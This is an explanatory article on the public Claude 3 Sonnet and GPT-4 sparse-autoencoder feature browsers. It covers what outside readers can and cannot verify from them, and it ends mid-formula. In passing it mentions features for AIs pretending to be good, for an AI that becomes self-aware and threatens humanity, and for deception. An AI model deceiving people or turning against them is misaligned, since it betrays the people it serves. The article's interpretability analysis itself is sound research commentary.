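# Public feature browsers for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: what outsiders can check

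## Sparse autoencoders and the browsers built on them

A feature browser is a public web page where readers can look up individual units of a language model's internal activity and see text that activates each one. Anthropic released one on 21 May 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model, and OpenAI released one for GPT-4 on 6 June 2024. The units in both come from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the large model's activity from a few active parts at a time. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had identified "how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet". Neither company released the model or the autoencoder behind its browser, so outsiders can check such a claim using only the web page and a research paper.

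*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) included a browser for a single-layer transformer (transformers are the network design behind Claude and GPT-4). The 2024 browsers applied the same idea to models in everyday use.

### Why the raw activity is hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds to those numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The vector also depends on earlier tokens, so it can carry information that the current word lacks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Anthropic's browser, describes a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the text continues "John feels". A unit linked to sadness is active on those last two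 words, though neither is a sad word. The paper uses vectors from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI's paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), uses vectors from five sixths of the way through GPT-4.

Individual neurons, the units in a network that each output a single number, are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active narrows things down very little. The separate numbers in the residual stream are no easier to interpret because the stream has, to a first approximation, no preferred axes. Its twelfth number, for example, means no more than any other direction through the same space. The activity is also dense. According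 to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), neural activations respond to every input, while only a small fraction of all concepts is relevant in any one context.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A vector of *D* numbers has room for only *D* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could give each concept one of these directions and so represent more concepts than it has dimensions, though concepts whose directions overlap slightly would interfere with one another. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), point out that this helps only if each concept is rarely present, since otherwise the interference outweighs the benefit. That suggests the concepts could be separated by finding a set of directions such that a few of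 them at a time add up to each vector the model produces. Templeton and colleagues find the hypothesis useful in practice but concede that it has had little testing.

### Encoder, active features, decoder

A sparse autoencoder carries out this search in two steps. Its first layer, the encoder, holds one row of weights and one offset for each unit. It multiplies the row with the model's vector **x**, adds the offset, and replaces any negative result with zero (an operation with the name ReLU):

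$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Each such unit is a *feature*, and all the features one autoencoder has learned make up its *dictionary*. In its paper, OpenAI calls features "latents". Anthropic trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million. On average, fewer than 300 features in each Anthropic dictionary are above zero at a given token.

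The second layer, the decoder, holds one direction for each feature. It adds up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its strength, plus a constant, and the sum is the autoencoder's attempt at the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Here *F* is the size of the dictionary. A feature's *activation* is how strongly it responds at one token. Anthropic calculates this by multiplying *f* by the length of the feature's decoder direction, so it measures how much the feature adds to the sum. The rebuilt vector is an approximation. Anthropic's autoencoders account for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, and no feature page can show what the remainder contains.

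Without some pressure towards sparsity, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token and none of them would need to mean anything. Anthropic applies the pressure through an L1 penalty, a charge on the total activation, with a coefficient λ that sets the price:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \left( \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_F) \right)$$

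The first term is the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. Each *s* is the activation of one feature at that token, and the average runs over the training data.

OpenAI uses a rule called TopK, which keeps the encoder's *k* largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises only the reconstruction error. This choice affects what appears on a browser page. An L1 penalty shrinks all activations towards zero, while TopK removes the smallest ones. Gao and colleagues report that, as a result, randomly sampled texts that activate a feature are more consistent in theme. They also acknowledge a drawback, which is that every token gets exactly *k* features whether or not that number suits it.

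Both training objectives reward a good reconstruction from few parts, and neither includes anything about meaning. Templeton and colleagues call this only a proxy for the interpretability they want. After training, a person or a language model writes the *label*, a short description of what a feature responds to, by reading a selection of activating texts and identifying what they have in common. Features also depend on the dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in Anthropic's 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. A feature is therefore a unit of a particular autoencoder, and it may or may not also be a natural part of the model.

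### From one token to the page

Templeton and colleagues print several examples for their best-known feature, including a fragment of a travel story in which the writer's party hopes "to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset". When Claude 3 Sonnet processes this fragment, its middle layer holds a vector for the token "Bridge". The vector also reflects "Golden Gate", because those words came before.

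The encoder of the 34-million-feature dictionary computes a value for every feature. Feature 31,164,353 has a row of weights that lines up well with this vector. With invented numbers, their product might be 6.1 and the offset −1.1, which gives 5.0. A feature for an unrelated subject might get 0.7 and −0.9, which gives −0.2, and ReLU changes that to zero. Nearly all the other features also end at zero. The decoder then adds 5.0 times the direction of feature 31,164,353 to the scaled directions of the other active features, and the sum is close to the original vector.

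The browser uses only the activation value, 5.0, and does not show the vector, the encoder weights or the other features active at that token. Anthropic ran this calculation over a large body of public text and kept passages on which the feature was active. The web page shades each token in these passages, from white where the activation is zero to orange where it is strongest. The label, "Golden Gate Bridge", appears above the passages with the identifier 34M/31164353, which gives the dictionary and the feature's number in it.

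### Specificity and sensitivity

A label is a hypothesis about when a feature is active. It can be wrong because the feature is active where the labeled concept is absent, or inactive where the concept is present. Sorting every token or passage in a body of text by whether the feature is active and whether the concept is present gives four groups.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
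| Feature active | *a* (response fits the label) | *b* (false alarm) |
| Feature silent | *c* (miss) | *d* (silence fits the label) |

*Specificity* is how often the labelled concept is present when the feature is active, or *a*/(*a*+*b*). *Sensitivity* is how often the feature is active when the labelled concept is present, or *a*/(*a*+*c*). These are Anthropic's terms. In medicine, "specificity" instead means *d*/(*b*+*d*), which would be close to 100% for almost any feature that is rarely active. OpenAI's paper uses precision and recall to grade the explanation as a predictor of the feature, so its "recall" corresponds to specificity here and its "precision" to sensitivity.

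A page of activating text fills only the top row of the table. A reader can count *a* and *b* from it and so estimate specificity, at least for the passages shown, but the page has no information about *c*. Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages in a collection, and 95 of them mention the bridge. Its specificity is 95%. If the collection has 5 more bridge passages on which the feature is inactive, its sensitivity is also 95%. If it has 9,405 more, the sensitivity is 1%. The browser page would be the same in both cases, because the activating passages are the same.

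Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier OpenAI work that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every instance of "stop" earned a high score because the word appeared wherever the feature was active. The score gave little weight to the other uses of "stop", where the feature was inactive. They add that such errors get worse as dictionaries grow and features become narrower, as was happening at both companies.

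Showing activating text makes sense because any one feature is inactive on almost all text, so Templeton and colleagues treat inactivity as the default and try to explain activation. These examples help a reader guess what a feature responds to, but they are much less useful for testing the guess. Templeton and colleagues say they had more trouble measuring sensitivity than specificity. OpenAI says more directly that it has no good ways to check whether an interpretation of its own features is valid.

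### What stayed private, and three kinds of claim

To fill in the bottom row, an outsider would have to choose new text and compute the feature's activation on it. This requires the model's weights, which produce the vector **x**, and the autoencoder's weights, which turn **x** into an activation. Anthropic published neither for Claude 3 Sonnet, which it describes as proprietary for reasons of safety and competition. The paper also leaves out the model's size and the units on some plots. OpenAI released its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an old model with public weights, but for GPT-4 it released only the viewer. Outsiders can therefore repeat the steps of the Golden Gate example, with a different feature, on GPT-2 small but not on GPT-4.

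Which published claims, then, can a reader test with the browser alone? It depends a good deal on the form of the claim.

Some claims are only that a feature exists, such as the claim that a certain dictionary contains a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. One good example is enough to establish such a claim, even though the company picked it out of millions. Templeton and colleagues say that their first four examples are meant to show only that interpretable features exist. Readers can judge for themselves whether the label fits the highlighted passages, but they still have to trust that the colours on the page match what the autoencoder computed. The phrase "a feature for the bridge" is also ambiguous. It can mean a unit whose strong activations fall on mentions of the bridge, or a unit that responds wherever the bridge comes up. The passages show the first but not the second, which depends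 on the feature's sensitivity.

Claims about prevalence describe the dictionary as a whole, for example that most features are interpretable or that some share of them has a given property. Anthropic's "millions of concepts" is a claim of this kind, and so is OpenAI's more hedged description of its 16 million features as "oft-interpretable". Hand-picked pages cannot support such a claim, however many there are. It needs a uniform sample, in which every feature in the dictionary had the same chance of appearing, and a count of both failures and successes. The sampling matters because Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the random activations of their features, especially in GPT-4, do not yet fit a single meaning.

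Claims about a feature's influence concern what it does to the model's output, not just when it is active. Even a complete four-cell table could not establish them, because a feature could respond to the same thing every time and, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, still have no function. Testing these claims requires intervening while the model runs. In steering, researchers force a feature to a chosen value and see how the output changes. In ablation, they set it to zero and measure what it had contributed. Both require a working copy of the model and the autoencoder's weights.

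## What the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 browsers contain

Anthropic built its Claude 3 Sonnet browser into the research paper. In the web version, each feature's number links to that feature's page, so readers usually arrive having just read the paper's interpretation of the feature. A separate interactive map shows which features lie close together. OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4 is a separate site with a home page, and readers can land on a feature that nobody has described. It also covers GPT-2 small.

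### Which Claude 3 Sonnet features a reader can reach

Many features in Anthropic's three dictionaries are *dead*, which Templeton and colleagues define as not activating once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary are dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore has about 12 million live features, and only live features are likely to have any text to show on a page.

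It is unknown how many of the features have a public page. The paper names well over a hundred features. Its longest list, an appendix of features that might matter for safety, has 90 entries, of which 68 come from the 34-million dictionary, 22 from the 1-million dictionary and none from the middle-sized one. In the credits, the authors thank three colleagues for scaling the feature visualizations "to work for millions of features". Anthropic's software could evidently produce pages in bulk, but the credit doesn't show how many pages Anthropic put online. It is also unknown whether readers can open other features by changing the number in a page's web address. If they can, they could sample features at random instead of relying on the authors' selection.

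Bricken and colleagues placed a link to Anthropic's earlier feature browser, labeled "Browse All Features", under the title of their 2023 paper on a one-layer model. Anthropic's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet has no such link in that position.

Anthropic's researchers had better ways of finding features than the ones they gave the public. Their main method was to enter a prompt and see which features responded most strongly to a particular token. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues list the top five features in the 34-million dictionary:

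- the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
- a feature for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- a feature for "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges
- a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The paper's credits also mention an internal server for running the autoencoder, a tool that displayed the features active on one or several prompts, and another tool for steering. In the public browser, readers can look up a feature to see texts that activate it, but they cannot enter their own sentence to see which features it activates.

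The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took the 22 features in the safety appendix that come from the 1-million dictionary and looked for related ones among the appendix's entries from the 34-million dictionary. Only 7 had a counterpart, which the post presented as evidence that sparse autoencoders do not find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that the appendix was probably not exhaustive and bet, with 80% confidence, that the larger dictionary has counterparts for at least some of the listed features. The commenter added that outsiders could not check this without Anthropic's support, because they would need access to its feature map. The objection is a good one, because Anthropic's staff chose the entries in the appendix, so a feature missing from the list may still be in the dictionary. But it is untested, because neither person could search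 the 34 million features for the missing ones.

### The examples on a Claude feature page

The paper typically prints five short excerpts for each feature it illustrates. Templeton and colleagues describe these as representative examples from the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly. The excerpts were therefore selected twice, first by activation strength and then by the researchers. For more examples, the researchers direct readers to the feature's page, where a click brings up "a larger, randomly sampled set of activations".

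The authors explain in an appendix what they mean by "randomly sampled". They divide the range between zero and the feature's maximum activation into bands of equal width and draw texts at random within each band. This is a *bucketed sample*. In a *uniform sample*, every activation of the feature would have the same chance of appearing. They collect the top activating examples separately.

Suppose a feature's maximum activation is 10 and there are five bands, each 2 units wide. The top band might contain 50 passages and the bottom band 50,000. If the page shows ten passages from each band, a passage in the top band has a 1 in 5 chance of appearing, and one in the bottom band has a 1 in 5,000 chance. These numbers are invented. Anthropic's real ones are unknown, including the number of bands and how many passages it draws from each. Without knowing how many passages each band contains, a reader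 cannot work out what a typical activation of the feature looks like.

The LessWrong post also describes the pages as showing subsamples from evenly spaced intervals, not from deciles, which would each hold a tenth of all activations. It proposes printing the share of activations next to each interval, as in "Subsample Interval 2 (0.4% of activations)", which suggests that the pages did not give the shares when the post's author looked at them. With the shares, a reader could weight each interval and use the bucketed sample to make estimates about all of the feature's activations.

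The excerpts in the paper are also short, at about 100 characters or some 20 words, and often break off mid-word. Feature 1M/81163 is labeled "California", and Templeton and colleagues note that it activates most strongly on text after a mention of California, more than on the name itself. One of its excerpts refers to a place that is "home to Silicon Valley" but never names the state. Readers who know some American geography can infer which state it is. With a less familiar subject, the words that explain the activation may lie outside the excerpt, making a good label look bad. It is unknown how much preceding text Claude 3 Sonnet had been given when Anthropic recorded these activations.

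### Where the text and images come from

Templeton and colleagues took the examples from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, not from Anthropic's own training data. The Pile is a large mixture of text that researchers assembled for training language models. Anthropic left out one part of it, a set of books called Books3. Common Crawl is an archive of web pages.

The authors are less consistent about this elsewhere in the paper. In one passage they say the top 20 texts come from "our SAE dataset", which sounds like the data used to train the autoencoder, and in a later one they refer to "our visualization dataset". The appendix is the most specific of the three and is probably the one to follow.

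The difference matters to anyone who wants to check a published score. To measure specificity for four features, Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade roughly 1,000 activations of each one, taken from the autoencoder's training data. The passages on the Golden Gate Bridge page are different text, sampled by a different method, so a reader who grades them and disagrees with Anthropic's score has not shown that the score was wrong.

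The choice of collection also affects what kind of text the examples contain. Many of the excerpts in the paper look like film dialogue, such as one for the sadness feature, 1M/781220, with the line "Why are you crying?" Others come from comment threads, including a sarcastic one that mentions "hn", short for the technology forum Hacker News. The Pile includes film subtitles and Hacker News discussions, so it is probably the source of both. Readers can see how a feature responds to subtitles and forum posts, but they can check whether its label also fits legal contracts or medical notes only if the collection included enough of that material.

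Neither the public collections nor the autoencoder's training data include conversations in the format Claude uses with customers, in which human and assistant turns alternate. Templeton and colleagues warn that the examples may not clearly show what features focused on such conversations respond to. For example, they speculate that feature 1M/80091 plays an important part in representing Claude's persona as an assistant. The passages they print for it are scripted exchanges with speakers such as "Host", "Secretary" and "NPC" (a non-player character in a video game). A reader can confirm from these passages that the feature responds to scripted dialogue, but they provide no evidence about Claude's persona. Templeton and colleagues based that idea on what they saw when they ran Claude on conversations and when they steered the feature.

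The images are weaker evidence than the text. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on text alone, but some features also activate on images. For example, the backdoor feature activates on discussions of hidden ways into software and on photographs of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Templeton and colleagues chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and say they did not sample them at random. They also found a set of features that respond strongly to many images regardless of content. When they looked for features that respond to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they removed these by discarding every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. A few hand-picked images can show that a feature responds to images, but to learn how often it also responds to unrelated ones, a reader would need a random set, which Anthropic does not provide.

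### The map of neighbouring features

The map shows something that example texts cannot, which is how the features relate to one another inside the autoencoder. Anthropic measures the closeness of two features by the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

$$\text{similarity}(i, j) = \frac{\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \cdot \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,j}}{\lVert \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,j} \rVert}$$

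The value is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. A method called UMAP then flattens the many-dimensional arrangement into a picture, keeping neighbours together where possible.

Templeton and colleagues discuss three neighbourhoods in detail. The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further away, and those for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The neighbourhood of an immunology feature has separate regions for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and techniques such as vaccines. Features for legal and social immunity are far from the medical ones. The neighbourhood of an "inner conflict" feature has no clean clusters, though features for balancing trade-offs are nearer to those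 for legal conflict than to those for guilt and reluctance.

The map also includes features from different dictionaries. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries have a group of earthquake features, but the authors found nothing related in that area of the 1-million dictionary.

The authors conclude from these cases that distance between directions roughly follows relatedness in meaning. They encourage readers to explore neighbourhoods that the paper does not discuss, so an outsider can partly test this conclusion by choosing a feature, reading the labels around it and judging whether they belong together. However, a flattened picture distorts distances, so the reader can judge only rough closeness and cannot recover the cosines. Claude also wrote most of the labels. The reader can only start from a feature on the public map, and the map's coverage is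 unknown. The LessWrong commenter's remark about needing Anthropic's support suggests that the map covers much less than the full dictionaries.

### What Anthropic withheld or altered

Anthropic left out the model's size and the units on some plots, and used a simplified tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Templeton and colleagues give safety and competition as the reasons for these choices.

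Because the size of Sonnet's vectors is not public, outsiders can't calculate the ratio of features in a dictionary to dimensions in the vectors it takes apart. Researchers often use this ratio to judge how finely a dictionary divides the vectors. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* first assumes 12,000 dimensions, which gives a ratio of 2,833 for the largest dictionary. A footnote allows for up to 30,000 dimensions, which would lower the ratio to 1,133. A commenter guessed about 8,200, which would give a ratio of roughly 4,100.

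The simplified tokenizer affects the feature pages more directly, because their shading follows tokens. If the pieces of text on the page differ from those that Claude 3 Sonnet processed, one shaded piece might combine two real tokens or cover only part of one. Anthropic does not describe the simplification, so readers should not put much weight on the exact boundaries of the shading. This makes little difference for most labels, but it could matter for a claim that a feature responds to only part of a word.

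Anthropic also held back some unpleasant material. One feature responds to descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, and it had the strongest estimated influence on the word "cannot" when someone asked Claude how to make methamphetamine. Templeton and colleagues do not link to this feature's examples because of their content. They also kept the example texts for features about racism, sexism and slurs out of the main paper, but the appendix lists such features with their numbers and a warning that some examples include hateful content. When steering led Claude to invent an error message containing a real person's name, they removed the name.

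The unlinked feature is the most serious of these omissions for someone checking the paper. Its proposed role in Claude's refusals is one of the paper's more interesting safety findings, but readers have only the paper's short description of what activates it.

### The GPT-4 viewer

Gao and colleagues trained OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, but lacked the computing power to continue until it stopped improving. Only 7% of its features are dead by the same 10-million-token test, so about 15 million are live. Anthropic's largest dictionary is twice the size but has fewer live features.

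Very few of the GPT-4 features are open to the public. Willison (2024), a programmer who wrote about the viewer on the day it came out, copied a notice from it: "Only 65536 features available." That is about 0.4% of the dictionary. It is not known how OpenAI picked them, but an automatic cut-off seems likely, because the figure equals 2 to the power of 16 and is too large for a selection made by hand. OpenAI may have published the features with the lowest numbers. Willison mentions a feature numbered 5140, which would fit, but a single example is very weak evidence.

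OpenAI's viewer offers two main ways to find features. Its home page highlights some that the company found interesting, and a button opens one at random. The highlighted features are less informative about the dictionary as a whole, because typical features "are not of particular interest", as Gao and colleagues remark in their appendix. The random button avoids the company's selection, but it can only draw from features that have a page, and it is unknown whether each of those is equally likely to appear.

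Feature 5140, for example, seemed to Willison to mix three themes: divine approval, patients telling a doctor which medicines they take, and reports to the Admiralty. He had to describe the feature himself, which suggests that the page had no label from OpenAI. From his description, the three themes might have nothing in common, or the feature might respond to something like reporting to an authority. Finding out which would require measuring the feature's response to new sentences, some about authority and some not.

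A page consists mainly of text in which the feature is active. OpenAI gives one example in its announcement, a feature labeled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed", with five passages. One is about a toddler's bad days, another about software that has "warts", and a third about churches on an imperfect Earth. A fourth, about putting hope in the wrong places, fits the label more loosely. The fifth doesn't seem to fit, because it is about how sharp and lifelike our perceptions are and includes the exclamation "What perfection!" Perhaps the feature responds to the subject of perfection, whether present or absent. Readers can therefore question the label even in an example OpenAI chose for its announcement, though five passages are too few to settle on a better one.

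Each of these passages is about 50 words long, or close to 64 tokens, which matches the context length Gao and colleagues report for all their experiments. Readers of the GPT-4 viewer see much longer excerpts than those printed in Anthropic's paper. Because the context is so short, they may also be seeing most or all of the text GPT-4 was given. But since the features come from running GPT-4 on short fragments, a feature that tracks the plot of a story or the course of a long conversation would have little chance to appear. Gao and colleagues report that later tokens in a text are harder to reconstruct, and they suspect that this is because more features are present there. If they are right, a dictionary trained on 64-token fragments has missed some of what GPT-4 represents in longer documents.

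Like Anthropic, OpenAI shows examples from public text instead of its training data. The notice that Willison copied gives the source as "The Pile (uncopyrighted)", a version of the collection without five of its parts: Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenSubtitles, YTSubtitles and OWT2. It therefore lacks the film subtitles that seem to supply many of Anthropic's examples. Even if both models had an identical feature for sadness, the two browsers would illustrate it with different kinds of text, and readers might mistake a difference between the collections for a difference between the models.

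It is not known how OpenAI chose the passages. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that it visualizes a feature "by showing documents where it activates", which could describe top activating examples, a uniform sample, a bucketed sample or a mixture of these. This omission matters more than the missing details about Anthropic's bands. A reader can estimate a feature's specificity by counting how many passages fit the label if the passages are a uniform sample, but the count would probably overstate specificity if they are the top activating examples.

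It is also unclear whether the GPT-4 pages contain anything besides text, such as how often a feature activates or what happens to the output when someone removes it. Gao and colleagues describe GPT-2 small's features by both what activates them and what effects they have. One feature, for example, activates when an unexpected token breaks a repeating pattern, and it makes further breaks more likely. For GPT-4, they mention only what activates the features, such as one concept in several languages or technical ideas like algebraic rings. The viewer may likewise show effects only for GPT-2 small, but that is a guess. OpenAI describes the viewer cautiously, as giving "a sense" of what the features of both models "may correspond to".

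### The two browsers compared

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionaries | About 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million |
| Features reachable | Well over 100 named in the paper, and more on the map; total unknown | 65,536 |
| Ways in | Feature numbers linked from the paper; map of neighbouring features | Highlighted features on the home page; random-feature button |
| Examples per feature | Usually five in the paper; number on the feature pages unknown | Five in the announcement, for one feature; number on the feature pages unknown |
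| Sampling method | Top activating examples, plus random draws within bands of equal width | Unknown |
| Text source | The Pile without Books3, and Common Crawl; images chosen by hand | The Pile without five of its parts |
| Context length | Unknown | 64 tokens |
| Labels | Short descriptions, mostly by Claude and some by people | One in the announcement; apparently none on at least some pages |
| Activation frequency | Apparently no share for each band in 2024; overall frequency unknown | Unknown |
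| Effects on output | In the paper, for selected features; unknown on the feature pages | Unknown |
| Downloadable data | None announced | None announced for GPT-4; code and autoencoders for GPT-2 small |

The word "random" means different things for the two browsers. Anthropic's browser offers random activations of a single feature, drawn within bands of activation strength. These help a reader see how well a label fits when the feature is only weakly active. It is unclear whether OpenAI's browser offers the same.

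OpenAI's browser is better for examining random features. Its button lets readers sample features that no one chose for their appeal, though only from the 65,536 that have a page. In Anthropic's browser, readers start with features that Anthropic chose to discuss or put on the map. Anthropic's paper reports average results for 100 randomly chosen features, but readers can't examine the individual failures from those averages.

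Neither company describes any sample of random text on which a feature is inactive. Anthropic's bands lie between zero and the maximum, so they exclude such text by design. Every passage on a feature page is there because the feature was active somewhere in it, although the unshaded tokens show where it was inactive.

Readers also cannot convert the strengths used in Anthropic's steering experiments into values on the scale of its feature pages, a limit that the table's row on effects does not show. Templeton and colleagues give each strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, such as 10 times the maximum for the Golden Gate Bridge. They take that maximum from the autoencoder's training data, whereas the feature pages use public text, where the strongest activation could be higher or lower.

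### The static version and the state of the pages

In May 2026 Anthropic posted the paper as a static document on arXiv, a public server for research papers. This version adds an abstract and keeps the feature numbers, labels, printed excerpts and steering results. Templeton and colleagues still tell readers that they can click on a feature's number to see a larger random sample, and they still recommend the interactive map, but the larger samples and the map are available only in the web version.

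The feature pages are the greater loss. Without them, readers have a few excerpts chosen from each feature's top 20, and figures that show weaker activations for only four features. They lose the random activations, which were the only kind of random sample that Anthropic set out to provide for individual features. All that remains of the map is pictures of three neighbourhoods that the authors selected, so readers can no longer pick a different feature and check whether its neighbours make sense. Some code diagrams that were interactive on the web are now fixed images.

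It is unknown whether the feature pages, the map and OpenAI's viewer still work in late 2026. Without them, Anthropic's paper would still have printed examples for dozens of features, while OpenAI's announcement would have only five passages about a single GPT-4 feature.

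## What a selected subset of features can prove

Templeton and colleagues say their dictionaries contain too many features to inspect one by one, so they searched for features on subjects that interested them. Most of the Claude 3 Sonnet features shown in the paper came from such searches. What readers can infer from these features about the millions of others depends on how the researchers found them.

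### How the researchers searched

The simplest method was to run one prompt on a subject and list the features most active at a chosen token, such as "Bridge". The top features often related to punctuation, syntax or a particular word rather than the subject, so the researchers used sets of prompts. They kept only features that were active on every positive prompt, and often also required them to be inactive on some negative prompts. In some cases a Claude model wrote the prompts, such as varied stories of AIs pretending to be good.

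The researchers looked for features connected with Claude's picture of itself by comparing four positive prompts, including "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", with a negative prompt that asked about the weather. All five had the same chat format, so features for the format itself dropped out. The paper lists twelve features that remained, including ones for ghosts and souls, an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it, quotation marks, and employees doing a service job. The list depends a good deal on the negative prompt. If it had asked how a friend was feeling, some of the features about emotion would probably have dropped out too.

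"Scaling Monosemanticity" used a linear classifier to find the unsafe code feature, 1M/570621. The classifier was trained on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs to tell the two apart from feature activity alone. The paper found other features by inspecting the nearest neighbours of known features, measured by cosine similarity.

The remaining method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated influence on the next word. The researchers choose two possible next words and calculate how the gap between the model's scores for them, Δ, would change with a small change in the vector **x**. The attribution of feature *i* is then

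$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i\,(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\Delta \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

where *a* is the feature's activation and **d** is its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. A strongly active feature gets a low value if its direction has little effect on the choice between the two words. In a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the Los Angeles Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Attribution put both in the top five.

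Gao and colleagues used attribution on a dictionary of 131,072 features for GPT-2 small and quickly found features for profanity and for sexual content involving children. They don't say whether they found the GPT-4 features highlighted on the viewer's home page through the same kind of search.

All these methods favour some features over others. A prompt finds only features for subjects that someone thought to ask about, and attribution finds only those that influence the chosen words. Automatic labels add another bias. Templeton and colleagues say that labels made all their methods much more effective because they could see at a glance what a feature seemed to represent. A feature with a confused label was therefore easier to overlook, even if it was just as active.

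### What a search can establish

A successful search shows that a feature of a certain kind exists. If the concept is sharply defined, the match is very unlikely to be luck, even with 12 million live features to choose from. Suppose that one passage in 10,000 mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and that a feature's 20 strongest passages were drawn at random. The chance that all 20 mention the bridge is 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>, so the chance that any of the 12 million features would match by luck is still negligible.

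The argument is much weaker for a vague label that someone wrote after reading the passages. For example, feature 34M/12576250 in Anthropic's safety appendix is labeled "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic", which would fit a large share of all comment threads. The appendix lists this feature under deception and social manipulation, but the reason isn't clear from the label.

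For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues also built a direction without the autoencoder. They took the prompts that had led them to a feature and subtracted the model's activity on the negative examples from its activity on the positive ones. They collected the texts that most activated each direction, using the same software as for features, and could not interpret any of the directions. So the display does not make every direction look meaningful, although the researchers tried only a handful and judged the results themselves.

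A search reveals very little about how common such features are, and "Scaling Monosemanticity" is fairly open about this. It presents four lead features, including the Golden Gate Bridge, selected for their straightforward interpretations and "not intended to be a representative example of all features in our SAEs". It calls the Kobe Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With some other prompts, attribution mostly turned up features tied to the words of the prompt or to the model's output, with no interesting steps in between. The paper does not report the number of prompts tested, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

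Searching is still the right method for rare features. Anthropic's safety appendix has 90 entries, from two dictionaries with a combined total of roughly 13 million live features. If those 90 were the only safety-related features, a random draw of 100 features would include one about once in 1,400 attempts. There are probably more, but random sampling would still be a very slow way to find a feature for biological weapons.

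### What the shown features imply about the rest

Suppose a company shows a fraction *f* of its live features and a reader finds that a share *s* of these pass some test, such as having a label that fits. The passing features on show make up *f* × *s* of the dictionary. The hidden features make up 1 − *f* of it, and if the reader knows nothing about how the company chose, anything from none to all of them might pass. The true share for the whole dictionary is therefore somewhere in this range:

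$$f s \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; f s + 1 - f$$

The width of the range is 1 − *f*, whatever the reader finds on the pages. Suppose there were pages for 10,000 of the roughly 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary, making *f* about 0.08%. Reading them all would barely narrow the range. If every page passed, the true share of all features that would pass could be anywhere from about 0.08% to 100%. If half passed, it could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 99.96%.

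To prove with selected pages that most live features in that dictionary are interpretable, Anthropic would have to show more than 6 million pages, and every one would have to pass. The claim about "millions of concepts" is easier to prove because it is about a number, not a share. Two million good features, about a sixth of the live ones, would be enough, but 10,000 good pages prove only that at least 10,000 features are good.

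The bound assumes the worst about the hidden features, which may be too pessimistic. Anthropic's researchers could look up any feature, and they were convinced that there were many interpretable ones. Their view is some evidence, but readers have to take their word for it because the public pages don't provide the same evidence.

### How much a small random sample adds

With a uniform sample, 100 features reveal more than 10,000 chosen ones. Suppose 80 of 100 randomly drawn features pass. The share in the sample is 0.8, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible values for the whole dictionary:

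$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

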